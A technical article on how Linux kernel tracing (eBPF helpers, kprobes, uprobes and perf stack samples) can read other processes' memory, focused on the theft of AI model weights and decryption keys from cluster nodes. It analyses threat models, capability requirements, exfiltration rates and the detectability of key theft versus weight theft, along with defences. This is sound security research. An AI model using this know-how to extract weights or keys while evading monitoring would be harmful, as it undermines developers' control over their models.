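# eBPF, kprobes and kernel tracing as channels for reading process memory

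## Kernel tracing and the memory that holds model weights

Most of the servers that train and run AI models use Linux. Its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and shares it among all other programs, has tracing facilities that administrators use on a running system to count events, time functions and investigate why a program is slow or has crashed. The main facilities are kprobes, uprobes, tracepoints, perf and eBPF. Performance engineers and many security products depend on them because they work on programs that were not written with tracing in mind. Several of them can also copy data from the memory of any process on the machine.

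On a machine that handles a large AI model, process memory can hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that, together with fairly ordinary code, make up the model. It can also hold the key that decrypts the weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

### Why one process cannot normally read another

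A process is a running program together with the memory the kernel has given it. Every address a process uses is virtual, and the processor's memory management unit translates it into a physical address using page tables that the kernel maintains. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*, these tables form a hierarchy of up to five levels, and each entry at the lowest level points to one page of physical memory, typically 4 kilobytes.

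Each process has its own page tables, so the same virtual address in two processes normally leads to different physical pages, and no address in one process leads to another's private pages. If a process tries to use an address outside its own space, the hardware raises a fault. The kernel finds no valid translation and sends the process a signal that usually ends it.

The kernel isolates processes from one another but is not bound by that isolation itself. Processors run code at different privilege levels. Ordinary programs run at the lower level, called user space, and the kernel runs at the higher one, where it can edit the page tables and, according to Oregon State University's *Virtual Memory*, see physical resources directly. A program that needs something from the kernel, such as the contents of a file, makes a system call, which switches the processor into kernel code at a fixed entry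 point. Tracing code also runs inside the kernel, so the isolation between processes does not constrain it either.

### Probes, perf and eBPF

A kprobe is a probe on an instruction in the kernel. *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, explains that the kernel copies the chosen instruction and writes a breakpoint over its first byte. When a processor reaches the breakpoint, it traps into the kernel, which saves the processor's registers and passes them to a handler. The kernel then executes its copy of the instruction and continues with the next one. This took between half a microsecond and a microsecond on processors of 2005, and an optimised form that replaces the breakpoint with a jump took about a tenth of a microsecond or less. The registers are valuable because at the start of a function they usually hold its arguments, which are often the addresses of data.

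A uprobe uses the same method on an instruction in an ordinary program or library, without recompiling it. A tracepoint is a fixed event that kernel developers built into the kernel for tracing, such as the start of a system call. The perf interface, which a program opens with the system call perf_event_open, counts hardware and software events or samples what each processor is doing. Linux's standard profiling tool, also called perf, uses this interface.

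An eBPF program is a small program that a user loads into the running kernel, where it runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a probe hit, a tracepoint, a perf sample or the arrival of a network packet. It can call certain kernel functions, known as helpers and kfuncs, and some helpers copy memory. It stores its results in maps, which are kernel data structures that ordinary programs can also read, so the data it collects usually leaves the kernel through a map. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that eBPF appeals to people who run large fleets because they can change what the kernel does without rebuilding it or rebooting thousands of machines.

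A kernel component called the verifier checks an eBPF program before it may run. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's structure and rejects programs with, for instance, unreachable instructions. It then simulates every possible path through the program, tracking what kind of value each register holds, and rejects a program that would use a plain number as a memory address. The verifier originally allowed no loops but now accepts those it can prove will end.

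The verifier protects the kernel from faulty or hostile programs, but it offers far less protection to the other processes on the machine. A tracing program that calls a memory-copying helper correctly counts as safe under its rules. Sisto (2025), in *On the security of eBPF Linux kernel extensions*, lists a check against information leaks among the verifier's duties and notes that this check applies to unprivileged programs. He also classes helpers that read or write any process's memory as dangerous.

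Only privileged processes can use these helpers. Linux divides the powers of root, the traditional all-powerful Unix user, into capabilities that an administrator can grant separately. CAP_BPF allows a process to create maps and load more kinds of eBPF program, CAP_PERFMON allows tracing and performance monitoring, and the much broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN includes both. Linux Security Modules (LSMs) add a second layer of control. They run at hooks in the kernel just before sensitive operations, such as opening a file, and can block an operation even when the process has the right capabilities. SELinux and AppArmor are well-known modules. A newer one, BPF LSM, uses eBPF programs to determine whether to allow the operation.

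### From packet filter to general tracing

The practice of loading small programs into the kernel comes from network monitoring. Monitors ran in user space, so the kernel had to copy packets to them, including the many they would throw away. With a filter inside it, the kernel could discard unwanted packets before copying the rest. In *The BSD Packet Filter*, McCanne and Jacobson (1992) redesigned such a filter around a simple register-based machine, which suited the processors of the day better than the stack-based design it replaced.

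Linux gained kprobes in 2004 and perf in 2009, both unrelated to packet filtering. eBPF followed in December 2014, with Linux 3.18. Its name is short for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", and most accounts treat it as an outgrowth of the original 1992 filter. Gbadamosi and colleagues call this a misconception and say its developers chose the name only because people knew it. eBPF soon moved beyond networking. In March 2015 kernel developers merged a change by Alexei Starovoitov, eBPF's creator, that let eBPF programs run on kprobes.

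In *tracing, perf*, his description of that change, Starovoitov promised that the programs could not crash or hang the kernel and would finish in limited time. Confidentiality hardly came up, since only root could use the feature. Molnar, who passed the change on for inclusion in the kernel, wrote that unprivileged users might eventually get it too. They still cannot use it for tracing, although a process no longer needs full root privileges. Since BPF LSM joined the kernel in 2020, eBPF has been able to enforce security policy as well as observe. In *BPF and security*, Edge (2023) reports on a talk in which Starovoitov went through this history, in which BPF appears as both a security problem and a solution.

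### Weights and keys on their way to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel and usually have their own memory. The weights arrive at a server, or node, as files, which a careful operator keeps encrypted. A loading program on the CPU gets the decryption key, commonly from a key-management service on the network, then reads the file, decrypts it piece by piece and passes the result to the GPU's driver. The driver has the hardware copy the data from buffers in CPU memory to GPU memory. Some storage systems can write directly to GPU memory, but any file that the CPU decrypts must pass through CPU memory unencrypted.

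Training jobs also copy weights from the GPUs into CPU memory when they save a checkpoint, a snapshot from which they can resume after a failure. They do this regularly, and usually copy the optimiser's working values too. The job then encrypts the data and writes it to storage. Many systems let training continue while a background task does the writing, so that the GPUs don't have to wait, and the plaintext copy stays in CPU memory until that task has finished.

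Where the plaintext is stored depends on which software decrypts it. If the loading program does, the key and the plaintext are in the process's private working memory, which has no file behind it and which the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* calls anonymous memory. Many operators instead leave encryption to the kernel's disk or file-system layer. The key is then in kernel memory, and the plaintext goes into the page cache, where Linux keeps the contents of files it has read to avoid reading them again. The plaintext can stay there long after the program has finished with the file, until the kernel needs the space.

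| Stage | Where the data is | Can CPU-side tracing reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file, as read from storage | Page cache or process memory, as ciphertext | Yes, but it is useless without the key |
| Decryption key in use | Memory of the loading process, or of the kernel | Yes |
| Plaintext weights during loading | Process memory, transfer buffers, sometimes the page cache | Yes |
| Weights in use on a separate GPU | The GPU's own memory | Normally no |
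| Checkpoint before encryption | Process memory, transfer buffers, sometimes the page cache | Yes |

The "normally no" for GPU memory is partly an inference. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer, 2026) points out that eBPF's memory helpers read ordinary RAM and that eBPF programs cannot access memory managed exclusively by a third-party device driver. The paper studies Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates part of a process in an enclave the operating system cannot access. The helpers fail silently there. The same limit should apply to a separate GPU's memory, because the vendor's driver manages it. The inference is weaker for machines such as Nvidia's Grace Hopper, where the CPU and GPU share one address space and Linux can treat GPU memory much like ordinary RAM.

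This limit is not permanent. Kariuki and colleagues removed it for enclaves in debug mode by extending the kernel so that a driver can supply its own method of reading its memory, which the eBPF helpers then use. A GPU driver with such a method could let tracing programs read GPU memory in the same way. Enclaves in production mode remain unreadable because the processor blocks the read. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect confidential virtual machines from the host's kernel, but the guest's kernel is inside the protected area with the weights, as is any tracing program that runs in it.

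Model weights are also much larger than the keys that encrypt them. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and copying that much through eBPF maps and out over the network would be slow and fairly conspicuous. A common type of encryption key has 32 bytes, so an eBPF program could hold it in its 512-byte stack. Whoever has the key can decrypt a copy of the weight file obtained by another route. Monitoring for large data transfers may therefore detect the theft of weights from memory, but it is unlikely to detect the theft of a key.

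### The attacker who already has the privilege

The threat is an attacker who can already attach probes or load tracing programs on a node and uses them to copy weights or keys from someone else's process. The attacker needs no flaw in the kernel or the target, and the target keeps running as before.

A malicious cluster administrator is in this position from the start. An outsider can reach it by taking over a tracing agent, a privileged monitoring or security program that runs on every node. Tampering with the agent's next update may be enough, because the operator's own deployment system will then install it across the cluster. Sisto's threat model for eBPF includes both a compromised software supply chain and malicious tenants of a shared platform.

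The threat does not include ordinary users without these privileges or attackers with a kernel exploit. An attacker of the second kind could use a verifier flaw such as CVE-2023-2163. To save time, the verifier skips paths that it has classed as equivalent to ones already checked. In some kernels from version 5.3 on, it could class paths as equivalent when they were not, and so take a register to be zero on a path where it held a large number. A hostile program could use that number as an offset to reach memory far outside its bounds. Huang, Sampson and colleagues explain in *SoK* that the helpers rely on the verifier and do not check memory safety again while the program runs, so no later check would stop it. Such flaws are fairly common, and Sisto counts 249 published vulnerabilities related to eBPF between 2014 and 2025. But each is a mistake, and attackers can no longer use it once developers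 have corrected it and the operator has installed the new kernel.

Reading memory through tracing is intended behavior, and no patch is coming. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that the kernel by default prevents one unprivileged user from accessing another's memory. Perf events and traces can expose enough to be a risk in most environments, so the administrator decides whether to expose them, and their use by someone with the administrator's permission "does not constitute a security breach". This is a reasonable position for a general-purpose kernel, since a debugger that could not inspect programs would be useless. The operator of an AI cluster must therefore decide who should hold the permission, and what software should hold it on their behalf.

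In a June 2023 post to the kernel's mailing lists, Yi He proposed a setting to switch off what he called offensive eBPF helpers. He argued that a process with CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON could use them to steal a web server's private key from another container. Containers are groups of processes that have separate views of the system but share one kernel, so tracing in that kernel can observe all of them. In his reply to the patch, *Add a sysctl option to disable bpf offensive helpers*, Starovoitov (2023) did not dispute that the theft would work. He answered that the same was possible without BPF and with CAP_PERFMON alone, but declined to explain how. If he is right, blocking only the eBPF helpers leaves at least one other channel open.

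What a defender can do also depends on which attacker has the privilege. An attacker who takes over a tracing agent starts with only the capabilities the operator gave it, so granting fewer capabilities limits what the attacker can read. A malicious administrator can grant more capabilities, change the kernel's settings or boot the node with a different kernel. A restriction helps against a malicious administrator only if root on the node cannot lift it, or cannot lift it without someone else noticing.

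## How eBPF programs read process memory

An eBPF program cannot read a process's memory with an ordinary load instruction, because the verifier rejects programs that use a plain number as an address. The program has to call a helper or kfunc that copies the memory. Linux has more than a dozen of these functions, which differ mainly in whose memory they can read and in what happens when part of that memory is not in RAM. One of the most common is bpf_probe_read_user, which copies from the process that was running when the event occurred.

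### One read, step by step

Suppose a security monitor records the name of every file that a process tries to open. To open a file, the process passes the kernel the address of the file's name, which is stored in the process's own memory. The monitor attaches an eBPF program to a kprobe on the kernel function that handles the request. When the probe fires, one of the saved registers holds the name's address.

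The kernel first checks whether another eBPF program is already running on the same processor. If so, it skips the new one and adds one to a count of missed runs. Otherwise, the program starts and receives the saved registers as its input. The processor is still using the page tables of the process it was running, called the current process, so an address taken from that process refers to that process's memory.

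The program calls bpf_probe_read_user with its own buffer, the number of bytes to read and the source address. The kernel checks that the source address is in the user part of the address space, turns off normal page-fault handling, and copies the bytes into the buffer.

Page faults are usually routine. A page can be valid but absent from RAM, for example because the kernel has moved it to disk or has not yet read that part of a file. When the process accesses such a page, the kernel fetches it and the process continues. Fetching may mean waiting for a disk, but a kprobe can fire when the kernel must not wait, such as while it is handling an interrupt. With fault handling turned off, the copy fails with an error if it reaches an absent page.

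Starovoitov (2023), in *[PATCH bpf 1/2] mm* listed several flaws in this copying function, some of which appeared when eBPF programs, probes or perf called it from an interrupt. One of its checks was suited only to ordinary process context and raised a kernel warning in an interrupt. The function also did not check whether the processor was halfway through switching from one process's memory to another's, when the page tables in use may not be those of the current process.

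If the copy fails, the kernel fills the whole destination buffer with zeros and returns an error code, so the program never receives partial data.

The data then has to leave the kernel. The program can store it in an ordinary map, which the monitor's user-space half can read at any time. For a steady stream of events, most tools use a perf buffer or a ring buffer. A perf buffer has a separate area of memory for each processor, which the kernel shares with the user-space half. The program calls another helper to copy its data into the buffer. The ring buffer, added in Linux 5.8, is one area for all processors. A program can reserve space in it and have the read helper write there directly, which avoids a copy. The user-space half might then write the data to a log or send it over the network.

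The target process only triggers the event. It receives no signal, makes no extra system call and is delayed by at most a few microseconds.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier checks each argument to a helper against a description in the kernel. For bpf_probe_read_user, the destination must be memory that the program may write to. The verifier must be able to work out the size's upper limit in advance, so that it can confirm that the buffer is large enough. The verifier treats the source address as an arbitrary number and accepts any value, whether from a register, a constant or a calculation.

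A stricter check on the user address would do little for the kernel's own safety, which the verifier is meant to protect. No check at load time could establish that the address will be valid later, since the process can release the memory at any moment. A bad address also can't crash the kernel, because the copy fails cleanly. The verifier checks the destination strictly because a write past the end of the buffer would corrupt the kernel.

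Zeroing the destination after a failed copy also matters because the destination may be kernel stack memory that still holds data from earlier work. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) records an AI model's examination of a proposed patch in Google's automated system for testing kernel changes. In an earlier run, syzbot reported that the verifier lets privileged programs pass such uninitialised memory to kfuncs and then treats the whole buffer as initialised. If a failed copy left the buffer unchanged, the program could mistake the old contents for copied data.

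Neither the verifier nor the helper checks whose memory the program is reading, so the main safeguard is the privilege needed to load the program. Kernel developers relied on the same safeguard when they fixed a different helper. Zhu (2022) found that the verifier treated certain pointers passed to that helper as integers, so the helper would read from any address it received. The fix restricted the helper to holders of CAP_PERFMON rather than making the verifier check the addresses, on the ground that BPF's security model already requires CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON to read arbitrary kernel memory.

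The kernel therefore decides whether to allow these reads once, when the program loads, although kernel lockdown can disable some of these helpers. The decision applies to the whole machine, so an operator cannot use it to permit reads of one process and forbid reads of another.

### The family of reading functions

Developers have added functions to the family since 2015, mostly to reach memory that the earlier ones could not. In the table below, a sleepable program is one that the kernel allows to wait, so it can call functions that fetch pages that are not in memory.

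| Function | In Linux since | Whose memory it reads | Must the program be sleepable? | If a page is not in RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bpf_probe_read | 4.1 (2015) | Current process or kernel | No | Copy fails |
| bpf_probe_read_user | 5.5 (2020) | Current process | No | Copy fails |
| bpf_probe_read_kernel | 5.5 (2020) | Kernel | No | Copy fails |
| bpf_copy_from_user | 5.10 (2020) | Current process | Yes | Kernel fetches it |
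| bpf_copy_from_user_task | 5.18 (2022) | Any process | Yes | Kernel fetches it |
| bpf_copy_from_user_str | 6.12 (2024) | Current process | Yes | Kernel fetches it |
| bpf_copy_from_user_task_str | 6.15 (2025) | Any process | Yes | Kernel fetches it |
| Dynptr kfuncs | 6.16 (2025) | As for the function each is based on | As for that function | As for that function |
| bpf_copy_from_user_mm | Under review on 8 September 2026 | An address space that the verifier accepts | Yes | Kernel fetches it |

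The original helper, bpf_probe_read, accepted both user and kernel addresses. On x86 processors the two occupy separate ranges, so the kernel can tell them apart by comparing an address with the boundary. On some other processors the same number can be a valid address in both, and the helper could not determine which was intended. In late 2019 developers split it into a user version and a kernel version, which were released in Linux 5.5. The old helper remains only on processors where the ranges do not overlap.

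The two versions are named for the kind of address they read, which does not fully determine whose data a program can read. On 64-bit machines, the kernel maps nearly all physical memory, including the pages of ordinary processes, into its own address space. This mapping is known as the direct map. A program that finds a page's address in the direct map can read the page with bpf_probe_read_kernel, whichever process is running.

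Sleepable programs arrived in 2020. According to Borkmann's *Merge branch 'bpf-sleepable'*, they could at first attach only to the entry points of system calls, a few functions for testing how the kernel handles errors, and two LSM hooks. Developers have since added other places, including uprobes. Every place on the list must be one where the kernel can safely wait.

Several functions exist mainly for convenience. A program that reads a file name does not know its length beforehand, but text in memory usually ends with a zero byte, and the functions whose names end in "str" stop there. bpf_probe_read_user had a "str" version from the start, and Rome, in *[bpf-next v4 1/2] bpf*, added the sleepable counterpart, with an option to clear the unused part of the buffer.

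The dynptr kfuncs use dynptrs, which are pointers that carry the length of their buffer, so the kernel can check bounds while the program runs. The older helpers require the verifier to determine a limit in advance, which makes it awkward to copy an amount that depends on values the program reads at run time. The dynptr kfuncs remove that difficulty, but they do not give access to any additional memory.

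The newest proposal would let security monitors read a program's arguments and environment variables before it starts. When a process starts a new program, the kernel puts these in a new address space that briefly belongs to no process. According to syzbot, the existing functions can then read only the calling process's old memory, so a BPF LSM program that has to approve the new program cannot see its arguments. The proposed bpf_copy_from_user_mm and its string version take a pointer to the new address space. In the patch's test, an eBPF program reads two arguments and two environment variables from a program that is about to start, then blocks it.

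syzbot was testing these kfuncs by 11 August 2026, and on 8 September syzbot still listed the patch as under review. It has also tested a narrower variant that accepts only the address space of a program being started. Both variants would be useful to a monitor that needs to see what it is approving. They would also add a convenient place to read secrets, because operators often pass passwords and access tokens to programs in environment variables. The narrower variant limits this to the moment of starting, whereas the reach of the general one depends on which pointers the verifier accepts, now and in later kernels.

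### Why Meta wanted to read other processes

Until 2022, the helpers for user memory could read only the current process. Yu, who worked at Meta and wanted to debug C++ programs running in production, then added a way to read other processes (Yu (2022), in *[PATCH bpf-next 1/3] bpf*).

An ordinary stack trace lists the functions that are waiting for one another to return, but it has gaps when the code is asynchronous C++. A function waiting for a network reply, for example, can leave the stack, and the program then tracks what to resume using records elsewhere in memory that are linked by pointers. To reconstruct the full chain, a debugging tool has to follow those pointers through the process's memory.

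Yu did this with a task iterator, an eBPF program that the kernel runs once for every task (Linux's term for a thread) on the machine when a user-space tool requests the list. The tool is the current process during such a run, so bpf_probe_read_user would read the tool's memory. The patches therefore added a helper that takes a pointer to any task and reads from the process it belongs to. They also made iterators sleepable, because some of the pages Yu needed might be absent from RAM.

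The test that came with the patches goes through the tasks on the machine and reads four bytes from each one's memory, at the address of its next instruction. It can do this without any of those tasks triggering an event.

Yu posted seven versions within twelve days, and the review mostly concerned the interface. The first version wrapped an internal kernel function and let the program pass flags to it. Starovoitov wanted the flags hidden in case a program's choices caused problems in the kernel. Andrii Nakryiko, another BPF developer, objected to the original name, bpf_access_process_vm, because "access" suggests writing as well as reading. He also asked for a string version, since profiling Python programs would be hard without one. No suitable kernel function existed, so the string version came later, as bpf_copy_from_user_task_str.

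Confidentiality came up only once. The reviewers had agreed that a partial read should count as a failure and leave the buffer full of zeros. When a participant named Gabriele asked why, given the extra time it took, Yu replied that it was probably for security and privacy, so that a failed read would not leak part of the data.

Nobody asked whether the program should have permission to read the target process. Gabriele mentioned process_vm_readv, the ordinary system call for reading another process's memory, but only to suggest an order for the arguments. That system call checks permission by comparing the two processes' users and privileges, checking whether the target has disabled inspection, and consulting the LSMs. The final patch, *[PATCH v7 bpf-next 2/4] bpf* (Yu, 2022), has none of these checks in the helper, so an SELinux rule that forbids one program to inspect another does not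 stop the helper. The helper first appeared in Linux 5.18, according to eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_copy_from_user_task*.

A check of this kind is technically possible. A year earlier, Zhu (2021), in *[RFC PATCH bpf-next seccomp 10/12] seccomp-ebpf*, had proposed letting eBPF programs that filter system calls read user memory. Because unprivileged users would be able to load these filters, the proposal made a read fail if the person who loaded the filter lacked the privilege to trace other processes and the current process had asked not to be inspected.

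Tracing programs are different because the people who load them are already privileged, and most kernel developers seem to regard that as sufficient. In a discussion of another patch, *[PATCH] mm, procfs*, one of them wrote that the BPF capabilities together with CAP_PERFMON allow a program to read "pretty much anything" in kernel or user memory. Zach, who works on Linux for Arm's Morello, reached the same conclusion. Morello is an experimental processor whose pointers carry hardware-enforced limits on what they may access. eBPF programs cannot hold such pointers, so the helpers cannot apply the limits. Zach argued that loading these programs already takes root privileges, and "we just have to accept" that they can read arbitrary user memory.

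They have a point, at least about this helper. A permission check in bpf_copy_from_user_task alone would achieve little, since a program that failed it could read the same pages through the direct map or wait for the target to run and use bpf_probe_read_user. But the argument depends on whoever loads a tracing program being entitled to everything on the machine. On an AI cluster that is often untrue, because a team may need to profile every job without having any right to the weights. The kernel's model cannot express this, so an operator who wanted to protect one process would need to restrict the whole family of functions.

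### What limits a read

Two limits on the non-sleepable helpers provide less protection than they seem to. The helpers read user memory only from the current process, so the program has to wait for an event that fires while the target is running. A process that is loading a model makes system calls constantly, so the wait is short. Zhu's 2021 proposal also warned that reads can fail on valid addresses when the page isn't in RAM. However, a key that the process is using, or a block of weights that it has just decrypted, will almost always be in RAM, and a sleepable program avoids the problem altogether.

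Buffer sizes limit how much a program can copy at once. The 512-byte stack is enough for a key or a file name. For anything larger, the program needs space in a map or a ring buffer, and a single record in a perf buffer cannot exceed 64 KiB. A program can perform many reads in one run, up to the verifier's limit on complexity, so these sizes affect how fast it can read memory more than how much it can read.

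These functions cannot read GPU memory, for the reasons given earlier. Once the weights are on a separate GPU and the loading process has released its copies, the functions normally have no plaintext weights to read until the next checkpoint.

A process can also use the system call memfd_secret to get pages that the kernel removes from its direct map. This stops bpf_probe_read_kernel from reading them through that map, and the kernel code behind bpf_copy_from_user_task rejects lookups of these pages. However, memfd_secret does not stop bpf_probe_read_user or bpf_copy_from_user when the owner is the current process, because both use the owner's page tables, where the pages are still present.

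The memfd_secret system call only partly protects a key held by a loading program. It forces the attacker to use a program that runs in the loader's context, but it does not protect against a probe on the loader's own activity.

### One key against 34 million pages

How much these limits matter depends on the size of the secret. One call to bpf_probe_read_user copies a 32-byte key. Copying the 140 GB of weights from the earlier example one 4 KiB page at a time takes

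140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million reads.

Larger reads lower the count, to about 2.1 million at 64 KiB, but the amount of data stays the same.

The number of reads gives less protection than it appears to, because 34 million reads take only 34 seconds of processor time if each takes about a microsecond. They take far longer if the program makes one read per event and the events are rare. A program that runs 100 times a second, as a sampling profiler might, would need about four days. An attacker who can choose a more frequent event, or make many reads in one run, can finish sooner.

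Moving the data is harder to speed up or hide. Sending 140 GB would fill a 10-gigabit-per-second connection for nearly two minutes. If the operator limits the node's outbound traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes about 39 hours, which gives the defender time to notice, but the limit doesn't hinder the theft of something as small as a key.

The key is therefore the more exposed of the two, provided that the attacker can also get the encrypted weight file. Finding the key in memory takes some knowledge of the loading software, since the key's address usually changes from run to run. But if the eBPF program is triggered by a call to a function that receives the key as an argument, it can get the address from the registers. Erasing the key soon after use helps against an attacker who arrives later or scans memory at intervals, but it does little against an eBPF program already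 in place, because that program runs while the key is in use.

If the administrator turns on a sysctl, Linux can also count how often each eBPF program runs and how much processor time it uses. Copying 140 GB would show up in these counts, but a single extra read would not stand out among the thousands that a normal agent makes every second. The kernel also keeps no log of individual helper calls.

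In both cases, a defender can see the program itself. Loading it requires a system call that the kernel can record, and an administrator can list the loaded programs and inspect which helpers they call. This is useful on a node where few programs should be present, but much less so where a profiler or security agent runs, because those tools legitimately call the same helpers. A call that reads a key differs from one that reads a file name only in the address the program passes. To catch key theft, the defender has to know which programs belong on the node and examine any other before it runs.

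## Reading memory through kprobes, uprobes and perf without eBPF

Blocking eBPF altogether, for example by building a kernel without the system call that loads eBPF programs, would disable many monitoring tools but would not stop tracing software from reading process memory. Kprobes, uprobes and perf are older than eBPF tracing and can copy data without it. Someone with root access can set up a kprobe or uprobe by writing one line of text to a file, and perf can copy part of a program's stack each time it takes a sample.

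### How the kernel handles a probe

When a kprobe fires, the kernel runs a handler and then executes a saved copy of the instruction under the breakpoint. Keniston and colleagues explain that to execute the original, the kernel would have to remove the breakpoint briefly, and another processor could run through that point in the meantime without triggering the probe.

A return probe runs its handler when a function finishes. The kernel first puts an ordinary kprobe at the start of the function. When the kprobe fires, the kernel saves the function's return address and replaces it with the address of a small piece of its own code, called a trampoline. The function then returns to the trampoline, the handler runs, and execution continues at the saved address. Return probes suit functions that fill a buffer, because the buffer holds nothing useful until the function finishes.

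Kprobes can go almost anywhere in the kernel except in the code that implements them and a list of functions where a probe could trigger itself again. An operator could in principle add the kernel's decryption functions to this list when building the kernel, but that would achieve little because the functions that call them handle the same keys.

A uprobe is attached to a position in a program or library file. The kernel writes a breakpoint into the memory of every process that has loaded the file or loads it later. Each process gets a private copy of the affected page, so the file on disk does not change. After the handler runs, the process usually executes a copy of the original instruction from an extra page that the kernel has added to the process's memory. The copy is placed there so that it runs with the process's privileges, not the kernel's.

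One uprobe on a shared cryptographic library can therefore fire in every process that uses the library. Containers often have their own copies of libraries, and a probe on the host's copy does not fire in processes that use those. But root on the host can usually reach the container's files and probe its copy too.

### Probes defined in a line of text

Administrators control much of the kernel's tracing through tracefs, a set of virtual files normally found under /sys/kernel/tracing. To create a probe event, an administrator writes a definition to one of these files and enables the event through another. Each time the probe fires, the kernel records the requested values in a trace buffer, which the administrator can read as text. An administrator can do all of this using only a shell, without an eBPF program.

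A definition names the place to probe and up to 128 values to record. Hiramatsu, in *Kprobe-based Event Tracing*, gives this example:

`p:myprobe do_sys_open dfd=%ax filename=%dx flags=%cx mode=+4($stack)`

It puts a probe called myprobe on do_sys_open, a kernel function that opens files. The probe records four values. The first three come from registers, and the fourth comes from memory, four bytes past the address in the stack pointer. In the sample output, the filename appears as 7fffd1ec4440 because the register holds only the address of the name. A return probe on the same function records the result of that call as fffffffffffffffe, or −2, the kernel's code for a file that does not exist.

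To record the name, the definition has to follow the pointer. It can take the value in a register, add an offset and read the memory at the resulting address. If that memory holds another address, the definition can follow that too. The kernel header file *trace probe* (Dronamraju) leaves room for 12 such steps, which is enough to get from a function's argument to a field deep inside a program's data structures. The definition can treat the result as a number, zero-terminated text or an array.

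In a kprobe definition, the letter u marks an address as belonging to user space. Hiramatsu warns that reading user memory without it might fail, and always fails on some processors. A read marked with u uses the current process's page tables, as bpf_probe_read_user does, and fails if the page is not in RAM.

A kprobe definition can also specify a fixed address in kernel memory to read, so it can reach another process's pages through the direct map if whoever writes it knows where in the map those pages are.

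Uprobe definitions look almost the same as kprobe definitions but can read only user memory. The user must find the function's position in the file, which standard tools can do (Dronamraju, *Uprobe-tracer*). Absent pages are less of an obstacle than with kprobes, because the code that collects the values calls copy_from_user, the kernel's ordinary copying function, which can wait while the kernel fetches a page (Dronamraju, *trace_uprobe.c*).

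The kernel turns each requested value into a list of at most 16 small steps. According to a comment in the same source file, the kernel does not verify these steps because they do not come from user space. The eBPF verifier does not check them either, and a rule that allows only signed eBPF programs would not apply to them.

### How much a probe event can copy

An array in a definition must have fewer than 64 elements, so with eight-byte elements it holds at most 504 bytes. In principle, 128 such arrays would total 64,512 bytes, but the kernel's buffers impose a lower limit. The uprobe code assembles each event in a buffer of one page, usually 4 KiB. It did not always check that the event would fit, so *Commit 373b9338* (Ma, 2024) capped the size to prevent access to memory beyond the buffer. Kprobe events have a similar limit by default, because a record in the ordinary trace buffer cannot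 be larger than about a page.

A 32-byte key fits easily. The 140 GB of weights from the earlier example would need more than 34 million events, and a probe definition is much less suited to that job than an eBPF program because it cannot loop or work out where to read next. Each time the probe fires, it reads the same fixed address or follows the same chain of pointers. A user-space program could keep replacing the definition, but this would be slow and would create many changes that an audit log could record.

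Hiramatsu also describes filters, which make the kernel keep an event only if its values meet a condition. An administrator investigating one slow program would use a filter to ignore events from all other programs. An attacker can also use one to reduce a malicious probe's output to a few lines.

### Stack and register samples

With perf, by contrast, the user does not normally specify an address. The kernel interrupts the processor at intervals, for example after a set number of clock cycles, and records what was running. According to the manual page *perf_event_open(2)*, a record can include the time, the process and thread IDs, the address of the current instruction and the chain of function calls that led to it. Most of this describes where a program was in its code rather than the data it was handling.

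Two of the options, both available since Linux 3.7, do copy the program's data. One records the user registers, which are the values in the processor's registers just before the process entered the kernel. On 64-bit x86, the 16 general-purpose registers hold 128 bytes. They mostly contain addresses and counters, but can also contain part of a key or of a password that the program is comparing.

The other option copies the user stack so that profilers can unwind it. A stack holds return addresses, local variables and saved register values. The kernel cannot determine which bytes the profiler will need, so it copies everything from the current stack pointer up to the requested size. If a function keeps a key in a local variable, the key is in the copy. Weights are much less likely to be there because they are far too large for a stack, which normally holds only pointers to them.

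The size field of a perf record has 16 bits, so the entire record, including the stack copy, must be smaller than 64 KiB. The copy can be shorter than requested, and perf reports how many bytes it contains.

An ordinary perf profile can capture a key by chance. Suppose perf takes 100 samples a second on each core, and a loading program decrypts a file in 1,000 pieces, with the key on its stack for one millisecond each time. The key is then on the stack for one second in total, so about 100 samples will contain it if it lies within the part of the stack that perf copies.

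An observer can choose when perf takes a sample. Since Linux 4.17, a process can create a kprobe or uprobe directly with perf_event_open and take a sample whenever it fires. A change in 2025 made CAP_SYS_ADMIN a requirement for creating a uprobe this way. These probes do not accept a list of values to record, but the sample can include the registers and the stack. Perf can also use a hardware breakpoint, which fires when a program reads or writes a chosen address. The sample does not include the memory at that address, although a register may hold the value the program has just read.

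Starovoitov replied in 2023 that a process with CAP_PERFMON alone could steal a key, but he declined to explain how. Stack and register samples fit his description, because CAP_PERFMON is enough to take them from any process on the machine. Setting the sysctl perf_event_paranoid below 1 gives every user the same ability.

### Saved profiles

The Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security* sorts the data that perf collects into four categories. Three cover system configuration, the names and addresses of programs and modules, and counter values. The fourth includes registers and memory contents. The documentation warns that this category can contain sensitive process data, which can leak through direct use of the perf system call or through the files that the perf tool saves.

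When perf records stack copies, it generally unwinds them later, when someone opens the profile, so the raw copies stay in the saved file until then. Perf creates the file so that only its owner can read it, but engineers move profiles to shared storage, attach them to bug reports and send them to colleagues. Anyone who receives one can search it for keys without any privilege on the original node. An operator can reduce this risk by having perf unwind the stacks on the node, keeping the resulting function names and deleting the raw file.

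Stack copies also produce a lot of data. With 100 samples a second on each core, 8 KiB of stack per sample and 128 busy cores, the volume is

100 × 8,192 × 128 = 104,857,600 bytes per second,

or about 6.3 GB a minute. The largest allowed stack size would multiply this by eight. Many nodes would produce less, since their CPU cores are often idle while the GPUs work. With 16 busy cores the figure falls to about 13 MB per second.

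At the full rate, a node produces 140 GB of stack copies in about 22 minutes. That is the size of the weights in the earlier example, though the copies would contain almost none of the weights. If the operator's profiling system sends raw samples to a central server, this large, legitimate flow of outgoing data would make it harder to notice a theft of weights by another route. Unwinding the stacks on the node also avoids this problem.

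### Comparing the channels

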